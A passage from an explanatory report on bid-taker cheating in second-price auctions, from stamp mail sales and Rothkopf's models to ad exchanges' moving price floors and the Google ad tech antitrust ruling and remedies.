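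Collectors could also protect themselves by paying an agent 1 to 5 per cent to bid for them in the room, which kept their maximum secret from the auctioneer. Bidders who leave a bid with the auctioneer are most at risk when they want the item more than anyone else does. *When does cheating on mail-in bids pay?* studies an open auction with no reserve and one mailed bid, and finds that the auctioneer can gain by cheating if the absent bidder's value is more likely to be the highest than the second-highest.

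### Are second-price auctions rare because bidders fear cheating?

Economists long believed that hardly anybody used second-price auctions. *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) gave two main explanations. Bidders fear cheating, and, more importantly in the paper's view, they do not want to reveal their true values to people they will deal with later. For instance, a contractor who wins a job with an honest bid shows suppliers how much room they have to raise their prices.

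Rothkopf and Harstad (1995), in *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions*, showed how fear of cheating could eliminate second-price auctions. They found that an honest seller will not choose one for a single sale. Suppose there are two buyers, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Sixty per cent of sellers charge the winner's full bid, 40 per cent are honest, and buyers cannot tell which is which. By the formula above, buyers bid 0.625 of their value. Dishonest sellers then earn about 42 on average and honest ones about 21. An honest seller could earn 33 in a first-price auction, so the honest sellers switch. Buyers who realise this will treat any seller still offering a second-price auction as a cheat.

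Their other model allows for reputation. A seller whom bidders trust, but who cheats whenever it pays, eventually destroys that trust.

The history of stamp auctions fits this explanation poorly. Trenchard estimated that at least several hundred companies had held second-price sales by post before Vickrey's paper appeared in 1961. Several of them had switched from first-price rules, the opposite of what the single-sale model predicts. From the 1930s onwards, most mail sales of stamps used the second-price rule. The model with reputation fits better, since these dealers sold to the same collectors year after year. Fear of cheating clearly made some collectors bid less, but dealers kept using the format.

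Pure second-price auctions stayed uncommon outside stamp sales, although Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* points to eBay as a widely used hybrid. Cheating is only one of many possible reasons. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, discusses the version of the format used to sell many items. His list of problems includes false bids by the seller, but also collusion among bidders, bidders' limited funds, the exposure of confidential information and low revenue.

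A seller may also be embarrassed by an auction that works as promised. In New Zealand's spectrum sale, the highest bid for a nationwide mobile phone licence was $110 million and the second-highest was $11 million, according to the textbook chapter *20.4 Vickrey Auction*. That gap was enough to make the format a political disaster, without any suspicion that the government had cheated. Publishing the losing bid is the obvious way to reassure a winner, but here it would only have drawn more attention to the gap.

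### Price floors that moved after the bids

Online advertising made second-price auctions common, at least for a while. When someone opens a web page, an exchange can auction the page's advertising space in a fraction of a second. In the mid-2010s, most exchanges for display advertising (banners and pictures on web pages) used second-price auctions with a reserve, also called a price floor.

Suppose the floor for a thousand views is $2 and the two highest bids are $10 and $4. The winner should pay $4. If the exchange raises the floor to $9 after seeing the bids, the winner pays $9 and cannot detect the change, just as they could not detect an inflated second bid. The exchange is allowed to set a $9 floor before the bids arrive, and that may even be a sensible reserve, but it breaks the rule if it chooses the floor to suit the bid.

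Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 report in the trade publication Digiday that some exchanges were doing this to "make extra cash off unsuspecting buyers". According to the report, the practice persisted because neither the website selling the space nor the advertiser buying it could see all the data. They would have had to compare records to find out which of them was losing money. The report, which did not name the companies, is evidence that people in the industry suspected the practice, but not of how widespread it was.

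Between 2017 and 2019 the large exchanges moved to first-price auctions, with Google's switching in 2019. This is what the theory of credible auctions would suggest, because changing the floor after the bids are in cannot raise what the winner of a first-price auction pays.

But the exchanges had another reason to switch. Websites had begun to use software that collected offers from several exchanges and took the highest. Suppose one exchange has bids of $10 and $4 and another has bids of $6 and $5. If both run second-price auctions and pass on the resulting prices, the first offers $4 and the second offers $5. The second exchange wins, even though the first had the advertiser who would pay most. An exchange that passed on its highest bid would win far more often. Competition could therefore have ended the second-price format even if every exchange had been honest, and we cannot separate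 the two explanations by the timing of the change.

### Allegations and findings about Google

Google was on several sides of this market. It ran an exchange called AdX, a buying tool for advertisers, and a *publisher ad server* called DFP, which is software that websites use to manage their advertising space and decide whose offer to accept.

The allegation closest to the moving price floors comes from the Texas lawsuit and concerns personal minimum prices based on advertisers' own bids. But the court findings concern competition and come from a different case, which the US Department of Justice and a group of states brought in Virginia.

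On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised the worldwide markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for display advertising on the open web, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* reports. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, a critical commentary on the case, the ruling found that Google had created dozens of policies to disadvantage competitors and manipulate auctions in favour of its own business. Three of them are well known in the industry:

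- "First Look" gave AdX a chance to buy advertising space before other exchanges could compete for it.
- "Last Look" let AdX see the best rival offer before making its own.
- "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped websites from setting a higher floor for Google than for other buyers.

Last Look shows how an intermediary can distort an auction without misreporting a price. Suppose a rival exchange offers $6 and an advertiser on AdX would pay $10. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, that advertiser might bid $8 without knowing about the $6. With Last Look, AdX sees the $6 and can win the space for just over that, so the website receives nearly $2 less. Vickrey wanted a trustworthy outsider to hold the bids until the sale, but the company that held these bids also owned one of the competing exchanges.

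The Virginia findings are good evidence that a powerful intermediary will shape auction rules in its own interest, but much weaker evidence about secret overcharging. Because a company can favour itself through rules it applies exactly as written, the ruling on monopolisation and tying does not establish that Google, like Purser, secretly broke a pricing rule it had announced.

The Department of Justice and the states wanted the court to make Google sell AdX and DFP. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the judge ordered changes to Google's advertising system but refused to break it up. She did not require Google to publish the code that decides DFP's auctions, according to Rijo's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

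The Department of Justice (2026), which had reason to present the result as a victory, says the court banned Google from favouring itself when it bids. AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers and connect to Prebid, an open-source system for real-time bidding. During the proceedings Google also agreed to disclose how its "black-box advertising auctions work" and promised that its buying tool would not bid in a discriminatory way.

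An explanation of the rules will help advertisers decide how to bid, but it will not let them check a particular sale, because they still won't see the other bids. The court will appoint a monitor to do most of that checking. Rijo (2026), in *PubMatic CEO says Google needs up to 15 months to open AdX*, reports that the remedies start 60 days after the final judgment and last six years. How much the monitor can verify will depend on what the monitor may inspect, which the two sides were still arguing about in early October.

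The government and Google disagreed about access to data and the monitor's powers in their rival drafts of the final judgment, according to Rijo (2026), *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. The government wanted Google to open AdX to rivals within 6 months, and Google wanted 12, with up to 24 for websites outside the United States. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Department of Justice may still appeal the refusal to break up the business.
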